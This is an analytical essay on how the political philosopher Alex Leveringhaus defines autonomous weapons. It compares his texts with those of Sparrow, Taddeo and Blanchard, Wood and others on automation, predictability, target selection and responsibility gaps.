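# Alex Leveringhaus on what makes a weapon autonomous

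## What counts as a weapon, and when its targeting is autonomous

Alex Leveringhaus is a political philosopher who writes on the ethics of war and military technology. Since 2013, much of this work has been about autonomous weapons, popularly called "killer robots", which can find and attack a target without further human help once a person has programmed them. Leveringhaus held posts at Oxford and Delft University of Technology while working on the earlier texts. Leveringhaus approaches the subject through just war theory, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when states may go to war and what they may do in it.

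In November 2012, *Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a treaty to ban "fully autonomous weapons" before any state had built one. The following April, Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made a milder proposal in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), asking states to pause some of the work while a panel drew up a policy. Leveringhaus responded that June, when the public dispute was only months old, in a short essay, *Much Ado About Killer Robots* (2013). He complained, as he does in later work, that no one can ban a thing without knowing precisely what it is. Both reports offered definitions, so his complaint must be that they were not good enough.

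Leveringhaus has tried to define autonomous weapons in several texts over nearly a decade, and his definition is not quite the same in all of them. The first is the 2013 essay. He then wrote a policy paper with the international lawyer Gilles Giacca, *Robo-Wars* (2014), an article with Tjerk de Greef of Delft in 2015, and the book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* appeared online in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2016 and in print in 2018. The most recent of these texts is *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook.

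### Design and harm

An autonomous weapon must be a weapon, which rules out a good deal of military hardware. Leveringhaus and Giacca reserve the term "robotic weapon" for robots that carry a payload and deliver it against a target. This excludes military robots such as the Dragon Runner, which fits in a backpack and helped British soldiers in Afghanistan find and dispose of homemade bombs.

In the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus gives weapons two characteristics. A weapon was designed specifically for a purpose, and that purpose is to harm another party. The harm usually comes from physical force, and it cannot be an accident or a by-product of how the thing works. Someone can use a butter knife as a weapon by stabbing another person, but it is still cutlery because it wasn't designed to wound people.

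The design test comes from the Australian philosopher John Forge. It gives a clear answer for knives but a less clear one for equipment whose purpose changes. The American Predator drone began as a surveillance aircraft and later carried Hellfire missiles. According to Human Rights Watch, US military lawyers reportedly saw no need for a new legal review because the aircraft and the missile had each passed one separately. Taken alone, the aircraft resembles the butter knife, because its designers built it for surveillance. But somebody also designed the combination of aircraft and missile to strike targets. The definition gives the sensible result only if one applies it to the whole system in its current form.

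The condition about harm faces a more philosophical objection, which Leveringhaus discusses in a note to the book's second chapter, *Autonomous Weaponry*. A soldier who fires a machine gun at an enemy needs only to put that enemy out of action. If the dead enemy miraculously came back to life after the war, the soldier's mission would still have succeeded. So perhaps the gun's real function is to disable, and killing is a side effect. Leveringhaus wants to stop weapons designers from using this argument to invoke the doctrine of double effect, the principle that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not intend.

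The note gives two replies. First, the gun more often than not disables people by killing or wounding them, so the harm is a means and not a side effect. Second, even if the dead could rise again, the gunner would have benefited from their deaths in the meantime and made them part of a plan. For Leveringhaus, a harm is a side effect only when the people who cause it neither benefit from it nor involve the victims in their use of the weapon. The first reply seems to be enough. The 2022 definition requires a design to harm, not a design to kill, and shooting a person in the leg to disable him harms him. The objection could at most change which harm the designers intended.

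Leveringhaus leaves cyber operations out of his analysis, although he accepts that machine autonomy matters a great deal there. He describes a software robot that moves from one computer to the next without its programmer's help, perhaps copying itself. The book gives two reasons for the exclusion. Philosophers have not worked out in what sense cyberspace is a military domain, and it is unclear whether rules made for air, land and sea apply to it. *Robo-Wars* adds that the existing rules mostly restrain kinetic force, which software cannot apply directly, although Leveringhaus and Giacca admit that it can sometimes have kinetic effects. The exclusion limits the scope of the analysis but does not mean that malicious code can never be a weapon. The definition says only that weapons *usually* harm by kinetic means, so code written to wreck a power station could still fall under it.

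### Autonomous at a task

The word "autonomous" is more confusing than "weapon" because philosophers already use it in a moral sense, to mean acting for one's own reasons. Leveringhaus denies that any of these machines are autonomous in that sense. Humans must program them, and Leveringhaus uses Immanuel Kant's language to call them "heteronomous," meaning that what they do has its source outside them.

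Machines can still have operational autonomy, a much more modest property, which the 2013 essay defines as the ability to carry out a particular task without an operator's assistance. Operational autonomy is always relative to a task. A drone that flies home by itself when its radio fails has operational autonomy in getting home and perhaps in nothing else.

Leveringhaus also avoids "unmanned," the usual word for drones, because it can suggest that no human being is involved. He calls drones "uninhabited" instead, since nobody sits inside one but a person flies it from somewhere else. With autonomous weapons, the two words would be closer in meaning, because the operator's role could shrink until the machine attacks without an operator, though somebody would still have to program it beforehand.

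From this, Leveringhaus draws three basic features of an autonomous weapon as a starting point: it is uninhabited, a human has to program it in advance, and it can then carry out more or less complex military acts without further help from an operator. The list separates autonomous weapons from remote-controlled ones, but it is broad enough that some missile defense systems already in service seem to fit it, so the difference between automated and autonomous weapons needs a separate account.

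### The kill chain

Leveringhaus and Giacca divide an attack into the five steps of the "kill chain" (observe, orient or analyze, decide, enact, assess), which helps show where that separation falls.

A remotely piloted aircraft circling above a road films the traffic and sends the pictures by radio to an operator who may be thousands of miles away. The operator observes the pictures, analyzes them to tell, say, an army truck from a farmer's, and decides whether to attack. To enact a decision to attack, the operator sends a command, and the aircraft releases its missile. The operator then assesses the damage from fresh pictures. Although machinery plays a part in every step and the operator sees only through sensors, the aircraft is a remote-controlled weapon because a person directs the central steps in real time.

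In both 2013 and 2022, Leveringhaus uses the example of an aircraft programmed to destroy enemy radar stations, which are suitable targets because they emit distinctive signals. The aircraft's sensors detect a signal, and its software compares the signal with a stored pattern, selects a station to attack and releases the payload. The sensors then register whether the signal has stopped. No operator carries out any of these five steps, though a person earlier chose radar stations as the target and sent the aircraft out. Whether the software's part counts as a decision is a separate question, which Leveringhaus discusses at length.

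Many machines fall between these two aircraft, and most of them are autonomous in something other than targeting. The X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft, could take off from a carrier and land on it again without a pilot's intervention. The manufacturer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, describes it as flying a preprogrammed mission "in response to mouse clicks from its mission operator." It therefore had a high degree of operational autonomy in flying. But it carried no weapons, and even if the Navy had filled its two weapons bays, an operator might still have picked every target and ordered every shot. In Leveringhaus's 2013 essay, a system that finds its own way through a complex environment but cannot apply force to a target without an operator is not a killer robot. The autonomy has to lie in the targeting, regardless of how sophisticated the aircraft is.

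### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the operator's role with the image of a loop, and Leveringhaus adopts the US military's version. An operator *in the loop* makes all the decisions and controls the machine remotely. With an operator *on the loop*, the machine runs by itself after programming, but the operator stands by and can override it. With the operator *out of the loop*, the machine runs by itself with nobody standing by.

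*Robo-Wars* and the book both count on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems as autonomous weapons. This follows from the third feature on the book's list, because a supervisor who is merely able to interrupt an attack is not assisting with it. The 2022 chapter uses a narrower definition. In it, Leveringhaus says that the technical term for an autonomous weapon is an out-of-the-loop system, and he contrasts this with on-the-loop systems, whose operators can still step in. He does not remark on the change. He does take his cue from a 2019 statement by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, against machines that take lives "without human involvement," and an operator ready to override the system arguably counts as some involvement.

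Other sources are similarly divided over whether a weapon counts as autonomous if a human supervisor can override it. The US Department of Defense definition quoted in Ariel Conn's *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (2016) explicitly includes such weapons. *Humanity in War* (2024), an article on human control over autonomous weapons, excludes them, but it also assumes that the person on the loop makes the decision to kill, whereas Leveringhaus's definition gives that person a smaller role. Human Rights Watch counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous only when the supervision is too limited to matter.

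Heyns pointed out that a robot's processing may take nanoseconds and that the supervisor may not have access to the information behind it, so that a person officially on the loop is in practice out of it. The robotics writer Peter W. Singer put the time available to veto the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, at half a second. Leveringhaus conceded in 2022 that the chance to override "might be vanishingly small." This is a problem for the narrower definition, because two otherwise identical weapons could be classified differently if one of them had a switch that nobody could press in time. The broader definition avoids this problem, but it puts a weapon whose operator has ten minutes to call off an attack in the same class as one that nobody can recall.

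The choice of definition also affects what Leveringhaus's own advice permits. In 2014 Leveringhaus and Giacca recommended that operators be able to override a robotic weapon at any stage, and called genuine out-of-the-loop systems undesirable. That advice leaves room for some autonomous weapons under the 2014 paper's definition, but rules them all out under the 2022 definition.

### A border robot and a test aircraft

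Two real machines come up often in this literature, and both are hard to classify. The SGR-A1 is a stationary armed robot, made by Samsung, that South Korea tested in the Demilitarized Zone on its border with North Korea in 2010. Its heat and motion sensors detect people and alert a command center, where soldiers can speak to whoever is there and decide whether to fire. So the robot observes and does some of the analysis, but people make the decision. *Robo-Wars* describes the SGR-A1 as remote-controlled, at least as of 2014, but adds that it could in principle identify and target people without an operator. According to Human Rights Watch, the magazine of an engineers' institute had similarly reported that the robot has an automatic mode "in which it can make the decision."

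The SGR-A1's hardware is identical in both modes, so its label depends on a setting. Under remote control, it has an operator in the loop. In automatic mode, with a guard watching who can stop it, it is an autonomous weapon by the definition of 2014 and 2016 but not by that of 2022. Without the guard, it is autonomous by both. Most definitions, including Leveringhaus's, refer to what a weapon is *capable* of doing once programmed, and on a literal reading a robot with an unused automatic mode already qualifies. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter of a Leiden University dissertation, does class the border sentries of South Korea and Israel as autonomous weapons. Leveringhaus and Giacca instead go by how the robot is actually operated. That seems the better reading if the question is who controls the targeting today, but it does not address concerns about how the robot might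 be used later.

Leveringhaus describes Taranis, BAE Systems' prototype British stealth aircraft, differently in three publications. The 2013 essay says that it tracks the signals of radar stations and destroys them "without the assistance of an operator," which would make it a clear case of an autonomous weapon. In 2014, after test flights in Australia, *Robo-Wars* reports that the aircraft carries no weapons, cannot select its own targets and is always under an operator's control, although it can take off, fly to a destination and find a predetermined object with little help. The 2015 article with de Greef calls Taranis semi-autonomous and places the operator "on the loop." It describes a planned trial in which the aircraft would search an area, identify a target and ask mission control for approval before attacking.

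The later accounts are safer to rely on. Human Rights Watch had already reported in 2012 that the Taranis prototype was unarmed and that the UK Ministry of Defence promised to keep any such aircraft under the control of crews on the ground. But the 2015 label of "on the loop" looks wrong by Leveringhaus's own definitions. An on-the-loop weapon attacks unless its operator stops it, whereas Taranis, in the planned trial, would not attack until somebody approved.

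The aircraft also does not fit the book's description of an in-the-loop system, in which the operator makes *all* the decisions. It fits Human Rights Watch's definition better, which covers robots that select targets themselves but deliver force only on a human command. Leveringhaus and Giacca allow for "in-between" arrangements in which people take some steps of the kill chain and the machine takes others. They also noticed that BAE promised to keep a human in the loop without specifying at which stage. In the planned trial, a human would make the decision to attack. By the 2013 essay's test, Taranis is therefore not a killer robot, although the essay used it as an example of one.

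## How an autonomous weapon differs from an automated one

Once buried, a landmine also attacks without an operator, exploding when someone steps on it. In 2013 Leveringhaus conceded that a landmine could therefore count as operationally autonomous. The same applies to missile defense systems, which are far more sophisticated. Armed forces have used both for decades, so if autonomous weapons are a new development, their definition has to include more than the absence of an operator.

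### Landmines and cognitive systems

In the same essay, Leveringhaus suggested that killer robots may differ from landmines because they are "cognitive systems" rather than mere mechanical devices. A cognitive system acquires information about its environment through sensors, analyzes it, decides how to proceed and carries out the decision. These functions correspond to the first four steps of the kill chain. They don't require a computer, and Leveringhaus noted that the essay's readers are cognitive systems too.

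An ordinary landmine explodes when a weight presses on it, without analyzing anything. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call such a device "automatic" because it reacts to a trigger and does not pursue a goal. Some newer mines are harder to classify. Russia's POM-3 discriminates to some degree before it explodes, which looks like a simple kind of analysis. Leveringhaus's answer therefore works for the traditional landmine but not necessarily for every mine.

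The distinction doesn't work for missile defense, as Leveringhaus acknowledged straight away. These systems have sensors and computers, and by any reasonable reading they are cognitive systems. The 2013 essay says only that they are not usually fully autonomous, because the machine gathers the information and carries out the decision, while people analyze the information and decide what to do. Leveringhaus was mainly asking why anyone should start worrying now if cognitive and partly autonomous weapons already exist, rather than trying to draw a line. The difficult cases are the defensive systems that perform all four functions.

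### A hundred seconds

Leveringhaus's 2015 article with Tjerk de Greef works through one of them. A modern frigate's sensors can detect an anti-ship missile as it comes over the horizon, roughly 30 kilometers away. The missile flies just below the speed of sound, at about 300 meters per second, so the crew has about 100 seconds before impact. They first try electronic countermeasures and decoys, then short-range missiles, and, as a last resort, a close-in gun such as the American Phalanx or the Dutch Goalkeeper. When the missile is two kilometers away, fewer than seven seconds remain.

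According to the article, navies accept full autonomy only at this last stage. Speed is one reason, since waiting for an operator to approve each burst of fire could delay the defense until it was useless. The article also describes close-in weapons as better than people at classifying, identifying and neutralizing hostile objects, and reports that human rights groups accept that purely defensive systems may work this way.

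The article also discusses Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets heading for populated areas. These rockets give an operator more time than an anti-ship missile does, but many more of them may arrive at once. Iron Dome can make targeting decisions by itself, although in 2015 an operator still had to approve each launch. In the book, a year later, Leveringhaus calls Iron Dome "automated" and uses it as an example of how missile defense systems can already perform complex tasks without direct guidance and are perfectly legal. The two descriptions are compatible only if the book describes what Iron Dome could do, since it was not attacking anything on its own while a person approved every launch.

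These texts use the two terms inconsistently. The 2015 article describes close-in guns as having "full autonomy", while the book calls missile defense automated. In 2014 Leveringhaus and Giacca even defined autonomous robotic weapons as those with "fully automated Kill chains." Any difference between automated and autonomous weapons must therefore lie in how the machine performs its steps, not in how many it performs. A Goalkeeper left to run by itself performs as many as Leveringhaus's autonomous radar-hunting aircraft.

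### More capable software and harder environments

Leveringhaus and Giacca proposed that future autonomous weapons may have more artificial intelligence than existing automated systems, comparable in certain respects to a human's, and might also carry out more complex tasks in more challenging environments. They explained the connection with the example of a robotic arm in a car factory. The arm needs very little intelligence because the assembly line is restricted and predictable, and each car door arrives in the same place as the last. A battlefield is not predictable in this way, so a weapon that has to navigate one without constant supervision needs much better software.

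This helps explain why the close-in gun seems more like the factory arm than a robot soldier, even though it is used in war. Very few things approach a warship at 300 meters per second, and the gun only has to recognize and hit one of them.

However, the difficulty of the environment depends on where someone uses the weapon. If a frigate sails from the open ocean into a strait full of civilian aircraft, its gun's task becomes harder, but the gun does not become more autonomous. The environment matters to the definition only indirectly, through the abilities a weapon would need to cope with it. "More artificial intelligence" is a comparison with whatever exists at the time, so a weapon that counts as autonomous today might later count as automated.

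### The tank hunter

In the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus tries to specify the extra abilities. He points out that both automated and autonomous weapons can be out of the loop, but an autonomous weapon responds more flexibly to its operating environment. For example, it could learn from experience to improve its later performance, and it might have more leeway in carrying out its programmed orders. This flexibility makes its behavior less predictable.

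Learning seems to be an example of flexibility here, not a requirement. The 2014 paper had already mentioned "automated elevator systems" that adjust their behavior based on what they learn. If learning were enough to make a system autonomous, those elevators would be autonomous rather than automated. The people using the weapon lose predictability when the machine has more flexibility and leeway, so predictability isn't a separate ability either.

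Leveringhaus's example is a weapon programmed to search for and destroy enemy tanks. Its programmer knows the target category, and the programming restricts the weapon to attacking targets in that category. But the programmer would find it harder than with an automated weapon to predict which tank it will attack, where, and when.

Suppose an automated gun covers a bridge and fires at any tank that crosses. Its owner doesn't know when a tank will come but does know where the attack will happen and which tank the gun will fire at. If the owner instead sends an autonomous weapon to search a valley with ten enemy tanks in it, the outcome depends on the route the weapon takes, what its sensors pick up and how its software chooses among the tanks it finds.

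Some of this uncertainty has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. Tanks move, so even if a weapon's only rule were "attack the first tank detected", its programmer could not say which tank it would destroy. An engineer who knew every tank's position and the weapon's route could still work it out. A weapon that picks its target using patterns learned from data may be different, because the engineer might be unable to predict its choice even with that information. Leveringhaus's "where, when, and which" covers both cases, but only the second shows that the machine itself is flexible, and a definition based on flexibility ought to separate them.

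A programmer who orders a machine to attack enemy tanks also may not know which objects are at risk, because the machine can only attack whatever its sensors and software classify as enemy tanks. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It could reliably tell a tank from a car but might not be able to tell a tank from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle.

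### A continuum, and what Sparrow finds new

Leveringhaus calls the distinction a "rule of thumb" and says any boundary between automated and autonomous behavior might be fluid. This fits a view in the earlier texts. Leveringhaus and Giacca expect the technology to develop in small steps from existing programming techniques, so that autonomous weapons will not be a radical break from earlier ones. They put these weapons on a continuum with other computer-based weapons. In the book, Leveringhaus says autonomous weapons are not unprecedented if placed on a continuum with precision-guided weapons.

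Leveringhaus agrees that autonomous weapons have precedents but denies that this makes them uninteresting. He reads the philosopher Robert Sparrow as holding that they are philosophically interesting only if their agency approximates that of humans, and that otherwise they are one more stage in the computerization of warfare, which has been going on since computers arrived.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, says that people often call a weapon autonomous when it is merely "fire and forget," meaning that after launch it can determine its own trajectory or pursue its target to a limited extent. He argues that such weapons, which include many existing systems, raise no ethical questions beyond those that other long-range weapons raise. A new kind of machine would act for reasons that depend on its own internal states, its "desires," "beliefs" and "values," and could revise those states and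 learn from experience. Its actions would quickly become somewhat unpredictable, though not random, since randomness is no evidence of autonomy.

Leveringhaus's summary slightly overstates the disagreement. Sparrow also says that this unpredictability alone raises difficult ethical questions, which is close to Leveringhaus's position in 2022. They still differ over what produces the unpredictability. Sparrow describes machines with something like a mind of their own, which raises the question of whether anyone is responsible for what they do. Leveringhaus's tank hunter has only a target category and some room to maneuver, with no beliefs or values.

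One of Sparrow's own examples supports Leveringhaus here. The US Air Force planned a small turbine-powered munition called LOCAAS that would search 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers and armored vehicles, and choose among three warhead configurations. Nothing about it resembles human agency. But the person launching it knows much less about what it will hit than a soldier who fires a guided missile at a tank already in view. This is a fairly large difference in degree, and Leveringhaus and Giacca warn that even small ones can have major legal and ethical repercussions.

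### Is unpredictability a matter of degree?

Other institutions have also used predictability to distinguish the two. In NATO's glossary, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, an automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, whereas an autonomous one may follow a course of action that is "potentially unpredictable."

But predictability depends on the mission as well as the machine. Wood shows how much a user can narrow the possible outcomes without changing the weapon's software. The anti-tank weapon that mistakes tractors for tanks is dangerous over farmland by day, but its user could send it somewhere else, or send it at night, when enemy tanks are still out and farmers probably aren't. The user could also set a timer to switch it off an hour after launch, and set the target parameters so that it attacks only objects that match several kinds of sensor reading at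 once. Enough such limits make the weapon's behavior fairly easy to foresee. Yet it would be odd to say that a weapon stops being autonomous because its user sent it to an empty desert with a short timer.

Unpredictability can also occur without autonomy. In another of Wood's examples, someone fires a gun blindly into the air and has no idea where the bullets will land, but nobody would call the gun autonomous for that reason.

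One could try to repair the criterion by comparing weapons under identical conditions. Given the same valley, tanks and timer, the more autonomous weapon is the one whose attack is harder to predict. This removes the influence of the mission, but it only ranks weapons, without setting how unpredictable one must be before it stops being automated. Leveringhaus can accept this, since he never promised more than a rule of thumb. Low predictability is then a reason to care about autonomy and a rough sign of it, but it doesn't define a separate kind of weapon.

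Wood avoids the problem by defining autonomous weapons much more broadly, as any weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention at the time, whether they contain AI, simpler computers or purely mechanical parts. This definition suits Wood's purpose of asking whether people can keep control of a weapon by setting limits in advance, a question that arises for mechanical and computerized weapons alike. It suits Leveringhaus's purpose less well because it puts a close-in gun and a tank hunter in the same class and makes even traditional landmines hard to exclude.

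### Learning before deployment and learning after it

Taddeo and Blanchard think a firmer line can be drawn. The UK Ministry of Defence has argued that the boundary is unclear because judgments of autonomy are subjective and depend on context, but Taddeo and Blanchard reply that computer science has a reasonably clear account of the difference. They count an artificial agent as autonomous if it can change its own internal states without the direct intervention of another agent. An internal state is the system's configuration while it performs an operation. The radar-hunting aircraft changes state when it switches from searching to attacking because a signal matches its stored pattern.

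Some autonomous agents can also change their *transition rules*, the rules that take them from one state to another. The aircraft would do this if, after a few missions, it revised what it counts as a matching signal. Taddeo and Blanchard call this an adapting capability. They criticize most official definitions for leaving it out, because it makes a system better at handling changing situations and also harder to predict. But their own definition makes it optional. They explicitly allow for an autonomous weapon that runs on fixed rules, such as a sensor that detects an incoming object and an algorithm that responds by firing. That is more or less a description of a close-in naval gun, so their definition includes the sort of system that Leveringhaus's book calls automated.

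Taddeo and Blanchard's optional feature, adapting capability, comes closer to what Leveringhaus has in mind, but it leaves out an important case. Much target-recognition software learns from a large set of images before deployment, and its developers then freeze it. The frozen model has no adapting capability because its transition rules do not change in the field. Given exactly the same input in the same state, it will normally produce the same output.

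That doesn't make it predictable in the way a hand-written rule is. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how such models can fail suddenly in conditions their training did not cover, even when a human would consider the change irrelevant. In one of its scenarios, a model trained on vehicles in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Nobody wrote down the rule the model follows, so a person can't read it to find out what will happen in the desert.

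Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore draw their line at the use of machine learning. They want special oversight for weapons that need it to function and use it in targeting, even if the model is frozen, meaning that it stops learning before deployment. A frozen model should probably count toward autonomy on Leveringhaus's criteria too, since these require flexibility and lower predictability but mention learning from experience only as an example. Continued learning would still make matters worse, because engineers can expect a frozen model to remain the one they tested, while a model that keeps learning gradually becomes one that nobody has tested. Wood rules out such weapons from the start.

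### The Lancet and the Harpy

The Lancet, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine, is a loitering munition, a drone that stays in the air until it has a target and then crashes into it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that it identifies targets independently and "reportedly includes AI-based autonomous targeting capabilities." These capabilities are only reported, and whether the Lancet counts as autonomous depends on what its software actually does. If an operator picks a vehicle on a screen and the drone only tracks it during the final dive, the Lancet is a remote-controlled weapon with an automated last stage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also note that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorized and automatic modes, as the SGR-A1 reportedly can.

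If the reports are right that the Lancet sometimes finds and attacks vehicles by itself, then it is a cognitive system working in an environment very unlike a factory. If it searches an area for any vehicle of a certain type, its operator is in much the same position as the programmer of the tank hunter. None of this requires the Lancet to learn during its flight.

Like the Lancet, the Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, but it dates from the late 1980s and homes in on radar signals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues put it among conventional weapons, which behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple. Yet someone who launches a Harpy may not know which radar will be switched on, or when, which makes it closely resemble Leveringhaus's radar-hunting aircraft. Both the Harpy and a self-targeting Lancet are autonomous by the test of "where, when, and which." If the test is whether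 an engineer with full knowledge of the scene could predict what the weapon will do, the Harpy looks automated, but the Lancet may not.

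## Who selects the target once the weapon is programmed

Leveringhaus's central thesis in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* is that autonomous weapons are "executors of targeting decisions made by their human programmers." On this view, a Harpy drone that dives on a radar station its launch crew knew nothing about did not select the target, although it seems natural to say that it did.

In the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus uses "programmer" to mean the person who deploys a weapon by giving it its mission parameters, including what to attack. This person is more like a gunner than the engineer who wrote the recognition software years earlier.

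### Acting under orders

Much of the reasoning already appears in the 2013 essay, where Leveringhaus answers critics who find it morally perverse for machines to choose their targets. Leveringhaus thinks these critics mistake the machine for a moral agent. A killer robot is an agent in a weak sense, because it interacts with its environment and adjusts its behavior. To be a moral agent, it would also have to be a fitting object of what the philosopher Peter Strawson called "reactive attitudes," which people adopt when they praise or blame one another. Leveringhaus argues that nobody would be justified in praising or blaming a device that humans engineered to carry out particular tasks.

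The essay then compares robots with soldiers. Soldiers act under orders, and robots attack the particular targets humans program them to attack, so neither chooses whom to attack. It argues that a military that let its machines decide whom to kill would in effect abolish itself, because the point of having a military is that soldiers don't choose their own targets.

Leveringhaus concludes that the targeting decision belongs to the person who wrote the weapon's instructions by fixing a target category. The machine can't make that decision because it acts on those instructions, much as a soldier does.

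Soldiers can act under orders and still choose their targets, which weakens the comparison with them. Orders rarely name individuals, and a rifleman ordered to hold a bridge still picks which attacker to shoot. The appeal to Strawson concerns blame, so it doesn't settle whether the machine chooses. Nobody blames a chess program for a bad move, even though the program picked it. The 2013 argument shows that a human gave the machine its task and that the machine isn't to blame for the result, but it leaves open whether the machine picks the victim.

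### Tam and the mortar

In the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus imagines a programmer called Tam, who programs a weapon to find and kill enemy combatants. Tam chooses the target category, which Leveringhaus calls the macro-choice. At this level, Leveringhaus says, Tam, not the machine, decides to take life. But the machine has some leeway in carrying out the instructions. It might attack Combatant1 and not Combatant2 or Combatant3, and it may be impossible to find out why. Leveringhaus calls this the machine's micro-choice, and puts the word "decide" in quotation marks when describing it.

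Some critics argue that a machine's choice between life and death violates the victim's dignity. In reply, Leveringhaus describes an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell toward enemy positions. The shell might kill any of the combatants nearby, or none, and we may never know why a particular one died, except that he was a combatant in the wrong place at the wrong time. Leveringhaus argues that the same explanation applies to Combatant1, so if the shell does not violate its victims' dignity, the machine's micro-choice does not either.

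The comparison shows that soldiers often die even though no one had a reason to kill them in particular. But a shell kills whoever is close to it, whereas a weapon choosing among three people might respond to something about them. If its software recognized tall men more easily, tall men would die more often, and "wrong place at the wrong time" would no longer fully explain their deaths. A combatant might reasonably resent that more than bad luck. Still, the complaint would be about the software's criteria, which people could test and change, rather than about a machine making the choice.

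Critics might also say that the artillery operator, unlike the machine, understands what it means to lose a life and has a life to lose. Leveringhaus responds by pointing to NATO's air war over Kosovo, in which pilots received coordinates, released their bombs from 15,000 feet without seeing their targets and flew home. They probably weren't thinking much about the value of human life. For Leveringhaus, either all such killing threatens dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of it does.

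### Three things "select" can mean

The US Department of Defense definition covers weapons that can "select and engage targets." In a 2016 interview with Conn, the political scientist Heather Roff complained that nobody really knows whether "select" means anything more than "detect." Later definitions break the process into more parts. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote a definition that a UN expert group recently agreed on, which describes the weapon as "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target." Bode and Huelss, who study how these weapons change international norms, also list tracking and prioritization as separate functions.

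Selecting a target could mean choosing a category, recognizing something as a member of that category, or picking one member to attack. Tam chooses the category, and the weapon's software then recognizes a figure as an enemy combatant and picks Combatant1. This distinction removes some of the apparent conflict between Leveringhaus and people who say that machines decide. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) says these weapons can act independently in "kill–no–kill decisions." That reasonably describes the recognizing and picking, while the executor thesis is mainly about the choice of category.

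Recognition causes the most trouble for the thesis, and the distinction between macro-choice and micro-choice does not address it separately. A micro-choice happens within the target category, so it presupposes that the machine has already sorted people correctly. Leveringhaus assumes this for the sake of argument but doubts that real machines could do it. If the weapon mistakes a farmer for a combatant, it has failed to execute Tam's decision, because Tam never decided to have farmers killed.

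*Targeting people* (2019), a paper by Article 36, the organization that coined "meaningful human control," describes how such a mistake can arise. People decide to attack without fixing the times and places, and sensors and algorithms then carry out the decision using stored profiles of targets. An anti-tank weapon may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. Similarly, a profile for combatants might also fit a farmer with a hoe if it describes, perhaps, a person-shaped source of heat carrying something long and metallic. Tam chose the profile or accepted someone else's, so the error may still be traceable to a person, but as a mistake about the profile rather than a decision to kill a farmer.

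### Deciding without knowing whom

Even when recognition works perfectly, Tam can't foresee which combatant will die, but Tam can still make a decision that covers that combatant. A manager who orders refunds for everyone the company overcharged in March has decided that each of those customers will get one, without knowing their names. In the same way, an instruction to attack every combatant in a valley covers each combatant there. If the instruction is to attack one of three combatants, however, Tam has decided that one of them should die, but not that it should be Combatant1.

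The German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn uses chess programs to argue that decisions of this kind belong to the machine. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2024) points out that such a program plays far better than its programmers, who could not have determined its move in a particular position. Misselhorn counts the program as an artificial agent, though not a moral one, because its behavior is goal-directed, intelligent and beyond its programmers' prediction. Misselhorn acknowledges that the software determines every move, but replies that human behavior might also be fully determined, and we would not stop calling people agents for that reason.

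This is a good argument that the programmers did not choose the bishop move, though they did choose to make the program try to win at chess. Applied to Tam, it leaves the macro-choice with a human, as Leveringhaus does, and gives the micro-choice to the machine. Leveringhaus, who grants the weapon artificial agency, can accept most of this. The executor of a will also carries out someone else's decisions, often with some discretion. The executor thesis is therefore defensible if it means that a human decided what kind of target to attack and the machine made the remaining decisions, but too strong if it means that a human made every decision.

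### The responsibility gap

If the machine decides what its programming leaves open, someone may have to answer for a result that nobody wanted. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has made no targeting error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wanted revenge for the robots it had lost. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial.

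Sparrow considers the designers first. They may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they can neither control nor predict what it will do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that might miss. But a shell does not choose its target, and Sparrow thinks that the more a machine really chooses its own, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Nobody can punish the machine either, unless it can suffer. So no one is responsible, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

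Leveringhaus replies that this lets the people who deployed the weapon off far too easily. They can't know exactly what it will do at a given moment, but they do know that it is likely to behave in ways they haven't foreseen, and that in extreme cases it might attack the wrong people. By deploying it anyway, they impose a risk on everyone in the area. That decision may be reasonable or reckless, but they are responsible for it either way.

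The reply succeeds partly because Leveringhaus has a much simpler machine in mind than Sparrow does. Sparrow accepts that the artillery comparison may be close enough if a weapon's autonomy only means that its actions are hard to predict. Tam is therefore in much the same position as the artillery officer by Sparrow's reasoning.

Suppose Tam tests the weapon properly and sends it to a remote area, and it still kills people who are trying to surrender. Tam is responsible for deploying it, but if the risk was reasonable, it is hard to blame Tam for the deaths. Artillery can also cause deaths like these. Sparrow allows for such accidents and objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Whether the objection applies to Tam's weapon therefore depends largely on how often it goes wrong in ways that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

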